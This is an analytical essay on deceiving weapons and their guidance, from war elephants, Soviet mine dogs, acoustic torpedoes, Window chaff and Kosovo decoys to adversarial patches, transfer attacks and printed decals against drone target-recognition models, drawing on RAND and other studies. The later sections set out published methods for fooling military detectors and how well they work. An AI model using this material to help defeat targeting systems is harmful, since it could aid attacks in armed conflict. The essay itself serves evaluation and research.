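In 1023 Sultan Mahmud of Ghazni, whose empire was centred on Afghanistan, was at war with the raja of Kalinjar in northern India. According to Feldman and colleagues, who cite a book from 1826, the raja's agents drugged the drinking water of Mahmud's elephants, which then rampaged through his camp. Mahmud ordered his men to kill the animals, but the mahouts regained enough control to lead them into a forest to recover. Feldman and colleagues call this the ancient equivalent of a "zero-day exploit", an attack on a weakness that the defender doesn't yet know about.

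The historian Muhammad Nazim gives a different account in *The Life and Times of Sultan Mahmud of Ghazni*. When Mahmud besieged Kalinjar, its raja made peace by promising him 300 elephants. Gardizi, a chronicler of the time, says the raja sent them without riders to test the courage of Mahmud's warriors, who caught the animals and brought them into camp. A later version adds that the raja had drugged the elephants first, but Nazim finds "no authority" for this. In both versions the elephants come from the raja, and no one tampers with Mahmud's water supply.

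The sabotage story should therefore carry almost no weight. Gardizi describes something closer to a failed attempt at exploitation. The raja released many uncontrolled elephants towards an army, and soldiers who knew how to handle elephants rounded them up.

### Dogs trained on the wrong tanks

During the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives underneath German tanks. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), mentions some individual successes but says the method was largely judged inefficient. The usual explanation, which she gives in a footnote, is that the dogs were trained with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. In battle the dogs looked for the smell they knew and headed for Soviet tanks.

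If this is true, it is the closest historical match to a failure of machine learning. The trainers wanted the dogs to recognise enemy tanks, but the dogs learned to recognise the smell of diesel, much as a recognition model may learn the dirt road on which the tanks in its training images happened to stand. Ordinary battlefield conditions exposed the weakness without the enemy having to discover it.

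The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. Crootof's source is a 2002 illustrated encyclopedia of weapons rather than Soviet training records or unit reports. The smell of fuel also would not have separated the two sides cleanly, because in 1941 the Soviet army still had thousands of older petrol tanks alongside its diesel T-34s. Popular accounts also describe dogs that shied away from moving tanks and gunfire and ran back to their own trenches. A frightened dog returning to its handler would run towards Soviet tanks whatever they smelled of. A test that offered trained dogs both diesel and petrol tanks, parked and silent, could have distinguished the two explanations, but nobody seems to have published one.

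### The case for handlers

Feldman and colleagues draw their main lesson from the mahout. They picture a soldier supervising three weapons that all run the same model. An enemy "need only find a single exploit" to defeat this arrangement, and the soldier can't change the model once the enemy has learned to fool it. Feldman and colleagues want armies to add a separate specialist, the AI operator, who doesn't fight. They compare this to the division of work on King Pyrrhus's elephants, where the mahout drove and soldiers fought from a tower on the animal's back.

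The operator would have several models with different designs or training data, watch displays of each one's behaviour, and replace or switch off any that performed poorly. An enemy may be able to jam the link between the operator and the weapon, so Feldman and colleagues add a "mechanical mahout", a second AI trained to imitate human operators, which takes over when the link fails. If this AI receives confusing information or goes too long without human supervision, ordinary rule-based software withdraws the weapon. They would also order weapons to disengage if many copies showed the same anomaly at once.

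They don't test any of this, even in simulation, so the case for it rests on history and general reasoning. The history supports part of it. At both the Hydaspes and Gaza, elephants became most dangerous to their own side or easiest to capture after they had lost their mahouts, but they had also been wounded, and we can't tell the two causes apart from the accounts. Having several models can also help protect against shared failure.

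But in the same battles, handlers were a weakness as well as a safeguard. Archers aimed at mahouts because killing one man disabled an elephant, and jamming an operator's radio link has the same purpose. Handlers could also change sides. A chronicle printed in *Indian Antiquary Vol 49* describes a plan by Ahmad Nizam Shah, a ruler in western India around 1500, to weaken a larger army. He told one of his mahouts to enter the enemy camp, befriend the keeper of its largest and fiercest elephant, and bribe him to let it loose among the tents.

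The mechanical mahout would be harder to bribe, but it is another trained model and would have its own predictable behaviour. If every weapon carried the same model, it would bring back the single point of failure that the operators were supposed to remove. The rule for withdrawing has a similar drawback, because an enemy who could produce the same anomaly in many weapons could make them all withdraw at once. That is far better than having them attack their own side, and unlike Hasdrubal's chisel it preserves the weapons, but it still gives the enemy a period without attacks.

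The comparison also makes the operator's job look easier than it would be. A mahout controlled one elephant, sat on its neck and had often known it for years. An AI operator would supervise many weapons from a distance through a screen, and some engagements would be over before a person could read the display. Even mahouts didn't always make their animals safer. Feldman and colleagues note that mahouts often gave elephants alcohol before battle, which made the animals more aggressive and harder to control.

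Modern dog teams may be a better model than ancient elephants because their rules are written down. Chen's (2023) master's thesis from Taiwan, *Non-human Combatants under International Humanitarian Law*, examines how the US Army trains and certifies its dogs, sets qualifications for their handlers and limits the use of force. Chen argues that such rules make a dog's behaviour reasonably predictable, and that similar rules for autonomous weapons could prevent armies from blaming operators for decisions they never controlled. But certification tests dogs only under the conditions that the examiners chose.

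### Where the comparison with machines fails

Crootof objects more fundamentally that every available comparison misrepresents autonomous weapons. Lawyers have compared them to ordinary weapons, human soldiers, child soldiers and animals. Crootof considers animals the best match in many ways. Animals act independently and sometimes unpredictably, but nobody can teach them the law of war or hold them guilty of a crime. Armies manage the risk by training the animals thoroughly and using them only for limited tasks.

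Crootof argues that the comparison with animals still misleads, because it makes autonomous weapons seem too independent. An animal always keeps some will of its own, but an army can rewrite a weapon's software or switch the weapon to a mode in which a person chooses the targets, and an enemy who hacks it may gain complete control. The comparison also limits how people imagine these weapons, because it suggests a single creature with a body. A future system might consist of sensors, vehicles and central software spread over a wide area, in which no single part would count as an autonomous weapon.

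Crootof asks which laws should apply and finds that animals offer almost none to borrow. The only mention of animals in armed conflict that Crootof found in the treaties on the law of war is a ban on booby traps attached to them or their carcasses. The comparison can still be useful for studying how enemies learn how a weapon behaves, but both of Crootof's complaints apply here too. Someone who thought only of elephants would look for ways to startle one machine, and might forget that an enemy could break into its software or attack the network connecting it to others.

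Elephants, unlike drones, also felt fear, so pain and loud noise could make them panic and try to escape. A noise affects a drone only if it has a microphone and software that uses the sound. The specific tricks therefore don't transfer directly to drones, and a machine's equivalent of panic has to come from its sensors and rules. A mahout could also see and feel that his elephant was frightened, while a recognition model can give a false target a high score with no outward sign of trouble. The displays that Feldman and colleagues propose are meant to provide that sign.

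Individual elephants also reacted differently to the same trick. The trumpets at Zama turned some of them back while others kept charging, so even a good trick worked on only part of the force. Identical copies of a model lack this variation, so a trick that works on one can work on all of them.

Machines are easier to correct, however. Antigonus's trainers had to accustom each elephant to pigs separately. A developer can retrain one model, for instance on pictures of vehicles in new paint, and install it in every weapon. Crootof adds that such systems can practise in millions of simulated encounters. This advantage depends on the developer finding out what went wrong. Antigonus saw his elephants run from the pigs, but the makers of a munition that destroys itself on the wrong target may receive no report.

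### Common patterns and missing numbers

Several patterns recur often enough in the better accounts to be believable. Opponents repeatedly succeeded by provoking an animal's existing responses rather than overpowering it. They often targeted the link between the animal and its driver. Animals that got out of control harmed nearby troops on their own side, as at the Hydaspes and on one wing at Zama. Experience also mattered, since Ptolemy and Seleucus had 14 years between the Hydaspes and Gaza to think about what they had seen.

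The accounts can't show how often any of this happened. Ancient authors didn't record every battle with elephants, and some chose stories because they were strange. Gerrard quotes a description of Aelian as always searching for "the picturesque, the startling, even the miraculous". Suppose that elephants panicked in 10 battles out of 100, and writers recorded all 10 of those battles but only one in five of the others. A modern reader would find 10 panics in 28 recorded battles and conclude that elephants panicked in 36 percent of battles, more than three times the true rate.

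The same bias affects the record of countermeasures. A trick that worked made a better story than one that didn't, so nobody knows how many failed. Accounts of a few failures survive, including Perseus's elephant-fighting unit and the special wagons that the Romans built to stop Pyrrhus's elephants at Asculum in 279 BC. The historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus says that they held the elephants back until Pyrrhus's light troops disabled the wagons.

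Commanders' willingness to acquire elephants is better evidence of whether the animals were worth having. Seleucus had seen elephants trample their own side at the Hydaspes and had helped to capture Demetrius's elephants at Gaza, so few people knew their faults better. A few years later, according to the Greek geographer Strabo, he gave King Chandragupta territory on the border of India in exchange for 500 elephants. In 301 BC, at Ipsus in what is now Turkey, Seleucus's side used elephants to block Demetrius's cavalry from returning to the battle, and Demetrius's father was defeated and killed.

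## Historical record: decoys against homing weapons and air defences

Every copy of a homing weapon follows the same rule, and by 1943 navies and air forces were exploiting such rules on a large scale. The German acoustic torpedo is the clearest case because nobody could correct it after launch. In the other well-known cases, people watched the radar screens or flew the aircraft, so their opponents exploited the habits those people had been trained in as well as the machines' responses.

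### The acoustic torpedo and the towed noisemaker

From September 1943, German U-boats used a torpedo that steered towards noise. It first ran straight, on a course that would bring it close to the target. Then underwater microphones in its nose took over, and the rudder turned the torpedo towards whichever side was louder, which usually led it to a ship's propellers. The German navy wanted it mainly to sink convoy escorts, which were small, fast and hard to hit with ordinary torpedoes, but whose speed also made them loud.

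Allied escorts countered the torpedo by towing a noisemaker several times louder than a ship. According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a postwar US Navy analysis, intelligence reports had revealed the torpedo by early 1943. The Allies already towed noisemakers to set off acoustic mines, and an American version for use against torpedoes was in production by July.

U-boats first used the acoustic torpedo in a convoy battle on 20–22 September. The Allies lost six merchant ships and three escorts, at least two of the escorts to acoustic torpedoes. *Canadian Innovations in Naval Acoustics from World War II to 1967* (Tollefsen, 2018) reports that Canadian scientists designed their own noisemaker on the evening they heard about the weapon, and that workers were fitting it to ships within 17 days. Legion Magazine dates the first experiments to 21 September and the sea trials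 to the next day. The larger American escorts were generally receiving noisemakers by January 1944.

It is harder to say how well the noisemakers worked. By the end of the war in Europe, the Allies had counted 51 probable hits by acoustic torpedoes, 32 of them on escorts and other anti-submarine ships. Only seven of the ships hit were towing a noisemaker. That suggests good protection only if U-boats often fired at ships towing one. The Allies seldom noticed a torpedo that missed, and the navy's analysts wrote that they had "no record of most of the failures."

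The German figures that could fill this gap disagree. Gregory's *Surface Ships defences* cites German records of 464 torpedoes fired and 77 hits, a rate of 17 percent. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, puts the number fired at 640, which would lower the rate to 12 percent if the number of hits is right. In January 1945 the Japanese naval attaché in Berlin reported a rate of 43 percent, according to *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking unit, OP-20-G. His figure probably reflects the beliefs of U-boat captains, who claimed 12 escorts in the September battle, four times the true number. If the lower figures are right, most of the torpedoes missed, but some of those would have been faulty or badly aimed.

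Trials give better evidence. In June 1944 the US Navy captured a U-boat with two of the torpedoes aboard, and testers observed 20 runs with them that October. The noisemakers protected the ship well, but one torpedo fired from almost straight ahead hit the ship on its way to the noisemaker.

The noisemaker worked better in the trials than the analysts had feared. Measurements in August had shown that the torpedo could barely detect sounds behind it, so it might have passed over the noisemaker, lost track of it and gone on to hit the ship. Instead, it swung so widely from side to side that it never passed directly over the noisemaker. This helped the countermeasure work, but its designers didn't know the cause. The analysts discovered only after the war that the noisemaker's clatter affected the steering circuits differently from propeller noise and made the torpedo turn late.

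The noisemaker also interfered with the escort's own sonar, made the ship harder to manoeuvre and let U-boats hear it coming.

In response, the German navy reportedly ordered captains not to fire at a ship with a noisemaker unless they were almost directly behind it. OP-20-G learned from decrypted messages that the torpedo became less effective in the second half of 1944, partly because of noisemakers and partly because conditions had become harder for U-boats in general. Germany was still testing an improved torpedo intended to resist noisemakers when it surrendered. Many later torpedoes send out their own sonar pulses, and The War Zone's *The Shadowy World Of Submarine And Ship-Launched Torpedo Countermeasures* reports that devices that only hide a submarine behind noise no longer work against most modern torpedoes.

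### Window over Hamburg

By 1943 Germany had divided the night sky along the bombers' routes into boxes. In each box, one radar tracked a bomber and another tracked a German fighter, while a ground controller directed the fighter's pilot towards the bomber. The radars picked up anything that reflected their signal strongly enough, so British bombers could flood the screens with false echoes by dropping metal strips, which the Royal Air Force (RAF) called Window.

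Both sides had known about this for some time but had held back in case the other copied it. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the RAF waited more than a year. O'Dell writes in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that German trials in 1942 so horrified Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, that he banned further experiments, even on ways to resist the strips. In June 1943 the German navy nevertheless authorised U-boats to release balloons carrying metal strips to mislead Allied radar. Although Germany already understood the weakness, its night defences were not ready when the RAF exploited it.

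On the night of 24–25 July 1943, about 750 bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped 92 million foil strips, which produced as many radar echoes as 11,000 aircraft. The RAF lost 1.5 percent of the bombers. It had lost 7.2 percent in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier.

The RAF lost 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 percent of its bombers in three more raids on the city within ten days. A thunderstorm brought down some of the aircraft lost in the last raid, so the figures overstate how quickly the defenders recovered. German controllers could no longer pick out a single bomber, but they could tell from the cloud of echoes off the strips where the whole stream of bombers was going. They began to broadcast a running commentary on its position, and fighter pilots flew into the stream and searched by eye. German fighters first used this method in strength on 17–18 August, 24 days after Window's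 first use, and the RAF lost 7 percent of its bombers. Bright moonlight helped the fighters that night.

New equipment took longer, but by early 1944 most German night fighters had a radar that Window did not affect. On 30–31 March the RAF lost 95 of 795 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg, the highest loss rate O'Dell reports for any raid on Germany in this period. The new radar, the clear night and the failure of a British diversion all contributed.

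Window remained useful against older equipment even after Germany modified its gun-aiming radars to reduce its effect. On 24–25 March 1944, strong winds scattered the strips and the bombers, and radar-guided guns shot down 50 of the 72 bombers lost.

By then the bomber crews had also become predictable. Most left their navigation radar on throughout the flight, and many aircraft carried a second radar that warned of fighters behind them. German fighters followed the signals from these radars to the bombers. On at least one night, German ground stations were tracking the bomber stream when it was only 40 miles from the British coast.

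Accounts of Window's long-term effect conflict. According to a 1950 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, losses fell by nearly half for some months and never returned to their earlier level. O'Dell gives average losses over Germany of 4.5 percent for the last five months of 1942 and 6.3 percent for January 1944. The two averages may not cover the same kinds of operation, but O'Dell's account is more convincing. He is an RAF officer who argues that electronic warfare decided the night bombing campaign, so he has little reason to exaggerate the German recovery.

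### A slow diagnosis at sea

The German navy took much longer to respond when it didn't know what had gone wrong. From the second half of 1942, its U-boats carried a receiver that detected the radar signals of approaching aircraft, which gave the crew time to dive. In February and March 1943, Allied aircraft began to use radar on a wavelength the receiver could not detect.

OP-20-G used decrypted messages to follow the German search for an explanation. On 7 March one U-boat captain reported, correctly, that the Allies had a new kind of radar and that the receiver was useless against it. The German navy's technicians instead assumed that the receiver was producing tones too high to hear, and added a visual indicator. The indicator happened to reveal signals from some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean, which convinced the technicians for about two months that they had solved the problem.

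Next they suspected that the Allies were detecting heat, so they covered U-boats with special paint. In August, after tests showed that the receiver gave off powerful radio emissions, they banned it for fear that aircraft were homing on those emissions. The Allies had considered homing on them but had given up the idea as impractical.

The German navy learned the real cause by September, about six months after the captain's report. Its first receiver for the new wavelength was almost useless because of its short range, until a better antenna made it effective in February 1944. The whole process took about a year, half of it spent on wrong explanations.

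### Making air defences reveal themselves

A missile battery that guides its missiles by radar must transmit to aim, and its transmissions reveal its position to the enemy. On 9 June 1982 Israel sent drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar towards Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Beqaa valley. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the drones. Israeli forces then attacked the batteries and destroyed most of them in a day.

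In October 1973 an Israeli attack on Syrian missiles on the Golan Heights destroyed only one battery. Israel's greater success in 1982 can't be credited to decoys alone, because by then it also had better reconnaissance, jamming and missiles that homed on radar signals, and it used them all together.

Crews can respond by keeping their radars off until a threat appears. Yugoslav crews did this for much of the 1999 war, which helped their batteries survive. But an opponent who knows about the habit can make a battery transmit by presenting something that looks like a threat. Can Kasapoglu, of the Turkish think tank EDAM, told Middle East Eye that Armenian crews did the same in 2020, when Armenia fought Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. He said Azerbaijan only needed aircraft that looked like military drones on radar.

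Azerbaijan apparently chose the Antonov An-2, a single-engine biplane that the Soviet Union first built in the 1940s for agricultural work. Fogel and Mathewson (2021) conclude that it had converted several to fly without a crew. Armenian forces filmed themselves shooting one down on 28 September, the second day of the war. Overt Defense's *Azerbaijan Reportedly Convert Ancient AN-2 Biplanes into Drones* (2020) counted half a dozen recorded losses in about the first week.

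The evidence that the biplanes exposed many batteries is much weaker. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020) says only that Azerbaijan "reportedly" used them to draw out the defences. Azerbaijan denied that the aircraft shot down on 28 September was its own, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Antonov An-2, Monday 28 September 2020*. There seems to be no reliable count of the batteries Azerbaijan found this way. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, most writing about drones in this war offered opinions without data.

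Armenia's military had said by 1 October that it suspected decoys, after an An-2 went down and no pilot ejected. But knowing about the tactic doesn't make it easy for a crew to hold fire, because an unidentified aircraft may be making a real attack.

Armenia also placed dummy missile launchers near real ones to attract Azerbaijani drones, but Oryx (2021), a site that tracks military equipment, judges that there were far too few to make a difference. So few dummies would hardly change the odds that a given launcher was real.

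### Dummy tanks in Kosovo

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to force its army and police out of Kosovo. The Yugoslav army hid its vehicles and set out dummies. NATO pilots generally flew high to avoid missiles and guns, and this predictable caution made the dummies more convincing. One pilot, who flew above 10,000 feet, recalled in NDU Press (2019) that decoys multiplied as the war went on. It was people who misidentified the targets, though they used aircraft sensors and guided weapons.

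At the end of the war, US officials said NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 guns and mortars. In May 2000, Newsweek published figures from an internal US Air Force report. Investigators had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter and verified the destruction of 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 guns, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian historian responds to pentagon report*. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reports that they found evidence of 58 successful strikes, compared with the 744 NATO had confirmed.

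The Air Force replied that the ground search was only one source of evidence, and that the Yugoslav army had plenty of time to remove damaged vehicles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* explains that analysts counted a strike as successful only if at least one source besides the pilot's report supported it. Fifty-five percent of the successful strikes had only one such source.

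NATO's review, published in September 1999, is the most useful for judging how well the dummies worked because it sorted the errors by type. The Independent reported the review's results for 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns.

| Result of NATO's review | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle confirmed on site | 26 |
| Hit supported by several other sources | 67 |
| Same hit reported twice | 19 |
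| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Known decoys made up 5 percent of the claims. If every strike that NATO couldn't confirm had also hit a decoy, the share would be 38 percent, so the true figure is probably between the two. A former NATO commander, quoted in Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick*, said the alliance had hit "a lot of dummy and deception targets".

Other evidence suggests that the count of 93 accepted hits was too high. According to *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk, 1999), NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks in the first stage of the withdrawal alone. *Nato dropped thousands of bombs on dummy roads, bridges and soldiers* (Evans, 1999) put the whole Yugoslav tank force in Kosovo at 300 and the number damaged at 13. If the figures of 250 and 300 are right, NATO put at most about 50 tanks out of action. Some of the 93 hits were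 on self-propelled guns, which narrows the gap between 93 and 50.

NATO wasted some bombs on the dummies, but nobody has shown that it wasted most of its bombs this way. The dummies also misled NATO about its progress, because it could count a destroyed dummy as a destroyed tank.

### How long each advantage lasted

The cases from the Second World War have the clearest dates, because both sides' records became available afterwards.

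| Advantage | First use | Reply | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic torpedo against escorts | September 1943 | Canadian noisemaker reached ships | 17 days |
| Noisemaker against acoustic torpedo | Autumn 1943 | Improved torpedo still in testing in May 1945 | More than 18 months |
| Window against radar-guided fighters | July 1943 | New tactics | 24 days |
| | | New radar in most night fighters | About six months |
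| New aircraft radar against U-boats' receivers | February–March 1943 | Effective new receiver | About a year |

Countermeasures took weeks when they required only a change of tactics or adapting an existing device, and months when they required new equipment. The Canadian reply was quick because the Allies had expected the torpedo and already towed noisemakers against mines. These were also urgent problems in a total war, with whole laboratories assigned to them, so a less determined country might take much longer. The record is also biased towards countermeasures that worked well enough for historians to write about them.

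Learned models could shorten some of these times, since developers can replace software without building a new radar and installing it in hundreds of aircraft, as Germany had to. But the designers of the new radar knew why Window would not affect it. A developer who retrains a model on pictures of one decoy can't be sure the model will reject the next design, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows.

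For the same reason, the developer may have trouble finding out what went wrong. If a drone attacks a dummy, the cause might be the dummy's shape, its colour or the ground around it. The German navy's technicians had similar trouble with their receiver, even though they had built it themselves and could take it apart.

The older countermeasures also depended on physical signals that real targets could hardly avoid giving off. A fast ship makes noise and a metal bomber reflects radar, so designers had good reason to make their weapons follow these signals, and opponents had to copy the signals convincingly. A cue that a model picked up by accident from its training pictures might be much easier to imitate or remove.

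Finding such a weakness could be faster too. The Allies waited nearly nine months to capture an acoustic torpedo and another four to test it at sea, and then observed 20 runs. An army that captured a drone and managed to extract a working copy of its model could test the copy on thousands of images in a day.

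## Experiments: fooling models that recognise targets

Since 2013 researchers have tested recognition models much as an army might test a captured one, and have usually found them easy to fool. Most of these tests are run on a computer, where the attacker can edit the image the model receives. Troops facing a drone can change only the scene in front of its camera, and the change has to work despite distance, glare and a moving viewpoint. A few teams have printed patterns meant to fool the model and put them on real vehicles or scale models. Their results range from complete failure to success in about 70 percent of cases.

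### Why small changes can fool a model

A recognition model combines many small pieces of evidence. Even a tiny colour image, 32 pixels by 32, contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a change too small to see in any one of them shifts the score for "tank" by 0.001. If all the numbers change at random, the shifts mostly cancel out, leaving a typical total of about 0.06. If every change lowers the score, the total is about 3, some 55 times as large. Real models do more than add, but the effect is similar. Dust and camera noise almost never produce changes that all lower the score, so a model can pass tests on noisy images and still fail against an opponent who chooses the changes.

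An adversarial patch is easy to see because it greatly changes a small part of the scene, but it can still mislead a model whose training images contained nothing like it.

Keeping a weapon's model secret gives only partial protection, because attackers can train a substitute and develop an attack on that. If the attack also fools the weapon's model, researchers say that it transfers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, explain that models with different designs often learn very similar features for the same task, so they can share weaknesses. An attack fails to transfer when it depends on something peculiar to the substitute.

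In one of the first such experiments, in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that it looked the same to people, but a model labelled it an ostrich. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces the pictures. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that altered images could still fool a model after being printed, and Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues fooled models with altered road signs, and Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a model classified as a rifle.

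### What the attacker needs to know

By 2020 researchers had published thousands of papers on such attacks. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, assessed how much of this research would matter in war. In the study's scenario, one side uses AI to search camera images, radar data and intercepted radio traffic for a valuable enemy vehicle, which the other side is trying to hide. The study covers only false negatives, in which the AI misses a real target, and leaves decoys for later work, so its conclusions don't apply to attempts to make a weapon waste its munitions.

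Their first experiment measured how much secrecy protects a model. They trained a small classifier to sort images into ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it got 73 percent right. They then attacked it five times, giving the attacker a different amount of information each time.

| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the training data nor the model's design | 18 percent |
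| The design only | 15 percent |
| The training data only | 16 percent |
| The training data and the design | 10 percent |
| The complete model | 8 percent |

The ten kinds were equally common, so random guessing would have been right 10 percent of the time. A black-box attacker could therefore lower the classifier's accuracy most of the way to that level.

These figures don't show how often a painted tank would escape recognition, because the attacker could alter every pixel and the classifier was deliberately simple. The attacker's substitute may also have been unusually close to the original, because the images in this collection are so alike. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor protected the classifier only slightly, raising its accuracy under attack from 18 to 20 percent.

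Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences. In the first, the defender trains several models on separate shares of the data and keeps all but one in reserve, in case an enemy steals the one in use. With three models, each scored only 10 to 12 percent under the same black-box attack, because each had learned from a third of the data. This is a problem for any army that installs different models in different weapons to make them less likely to fail together. It could train every model on all its data, but the models would then be more likely to fail on the same inputs. The second defence scrambled the pixels before the model received them. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 20 percent.

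### A Jeep in the desert

For a more realistic test, the RAND team drove a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The models were versions of Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector that draws a box around each object it finds. The team had trained them on satellite pictures, aerial photographs of cars, or drone footage of a Humvee.

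When the team inserted the patches digitally into test images, average precision fell to nearly zero. This score rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports objects that aren't there, so a low score can reflect missed objects, false ones or both. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a technical paper by five members of the team, reports that a patch cut the Humvee detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02. But its average recall, roughly the share of real vehicles it found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch had filled the picture with false vehicles without hiding the Humvee. A weapon confused in this way might waste its munition, but it might also hit the Humvee.

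The patch hid vehicles from the detector trained on aerial photographs of cars, reducing recall from 0.62 to 0.01. A random pattern of the same size reduced recall to 0.38, apparently just by covering part of the picture. Without this control, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the adversarial design.

The printed patches did much worse, although the two RAND publications describe the result differently. Zhang and colleagues write that the patches distracted the detectors at low altitude but stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet (30 metres). Hartnett and colleagues could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". Both teams evidently used the same footage, since the vehicle, the drone photographer and the type of attack all match.

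The two teams seem to count different things as an effect. Zhang and colleagues show frames in which a detector marks the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Hartnett and colleagues looked at what happened on screen, where false vehicles crowded the patch and real ones nearby disappeared. A Jeep that appears as two objects is still a target, so Hartnett and colleagues' stricter account is the better guide to whether it would have escaped.

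Hartnett and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure. They ruled out printing, because close-up phone pictures of the printed patches still produced false detections, and the desert setting, because patches inserted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The most likely cause was scale. On screen, shrinking either the patch or the picture around it by about a tenth was enough to remove the effect, and a drone changes the apparent size of everything below it whenever it climbs or descends.

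The test shows that fooling detectors with patches is hard, but not that a well-equipped opponent would fail. The team tried one type of attack and prepared only one patch to cope with changes of scale. The detectors were also weak. The one trained on satellite pictures had an average precision of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for the winner of a competition that used the same pictures, and it often mistook the Jeep for a building. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that even vastly greater resources would not produce patches that work in a wide range of conditions, but they call this conjecture.

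The 100-foot limit matters less for attack drones than for surveillance aircraft. Zhang and colleagues were considering surveillance aircraft, and estimate that hiding something from such distances would take a pattern at least the size of a football field. An attack drone flies right up to its target, so it comes within the range at which the patch had an effect. But its camera has already captured the vehicle from further away, where the patch did nothing. A drone that uses what it detected a few seconds earlier is therefore harder to fool than one that processes each frame separately.

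### Radar and sound

Zhang and colleagues also tested synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along its flight path. They worked entirely with simulated scenes, placing radar images of military vehicles on wider backgrounds and adding the bright echo of a metal reflector. The detector's average precision fell from 57 percent to 32 percent when the reflectors were on the vehicles, but stayed at 57 percent when they were placed randomly in the scene. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56 percent.

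Retraining therefore restored almost all of the lost performance against a trick the developers already knew. The team didn't test the retrained detector against a different reflector or arrangement. In practice, a bright spot would also attract human analysts' attention.

Zhang and colleagues expect this kind of cycle to be quick once someone notices the attack. They estimate that a software patch would take days to weeks to develop and hours to install, whereas new equipment took months in the Second World War. They don't estimate how long it would take to notice the attack. That depends on luck and on how often people check the results, and they have no reason to check when a vehicle has successfully hidden from a detector.

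In the last experiment, a program identified speakers from recordings with 82 percent accuracy. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced this to 70 percent, while three crude ways of degrading the recording reduced it to 75, 56 and 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software. But, as with the Jeep, the attack worked on a digital file and failed in the physical world, when the team played the sound into a microphone and sent it by radio.

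### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle for long. If a patch defeats the detector in 99 percent of frames, the detector still finds the vehicle in one frame in 100, or about once every 3.3 seconds at the 30 frames per second they assume. They consider this enough for good software to follow the vehicle.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the detector's errors in different frames are independent. A drone that watches the vehicle for 20 seconds captures 600 frames. If the errors are independent, the chance that the detector misses the vehicle in every frame is 0.99 to the power of 600, or about one in 400.

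But successive frames are nearly identical, and a frozen model gives similar scores to similar images, so its errors are likely to come in runs. Suppose the detector still finds the vehicle in 1 percent of frames, but these frames form one unbroken second in every 100. A drone with 20 seconds to look now has only about a 21 percent chance of detecting it. If the result depends on something that stays the same for a whole flight, such as the light, the drone detects the vehicle throughout one flight in 100 and misses it on the other 99. The average is 1 percent of frames in every case, just as the average number of failures was the same for the two forces of 100 weapons.

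RAND's own test suggests that errors tend to occur in consecutive frames, since the effect of the patches depended on altitude, which changes little from one frame to the next. A later experiment with printed decals also suggests this, since the detector's confidence dropped clearly at one of seven camera positions and hardly at all at the other six.

Isolated detections may not be enough for a weapon to act on, either. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, so the software has to match two sightings that far apart to the same vehicle. Designers may also require several detections in a row to prevent false alarms. If frames were independent, a drone that needed two in a row would take more than five minutes on average to get them. It would help the drone if detections came in runs, because after one detection it would probably detect the vehicle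 again in the next frame. The 3.3-second figure is thus a sound average for an idealised case, but a commander can't use it to work out how long a vehicle could stay hidden.

### Why newer tests disagree

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) ran the most careful of the newer tests. They developed decals in a simulated city, using only colours that a real printer could produce. They then stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed the vehicles from above, with and without decals. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, the detector found the vehicle every time.

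The true success rate could still be above zero despite 21 straight failures. If a decal works with probability *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is 0.133, so Shrestha and colleagues give that value as their upper bound. Their simulations had predicted a rate of 0.121. The test can't rule out that rate, because it would still produce 21 straight failures about 7 percent of the time.

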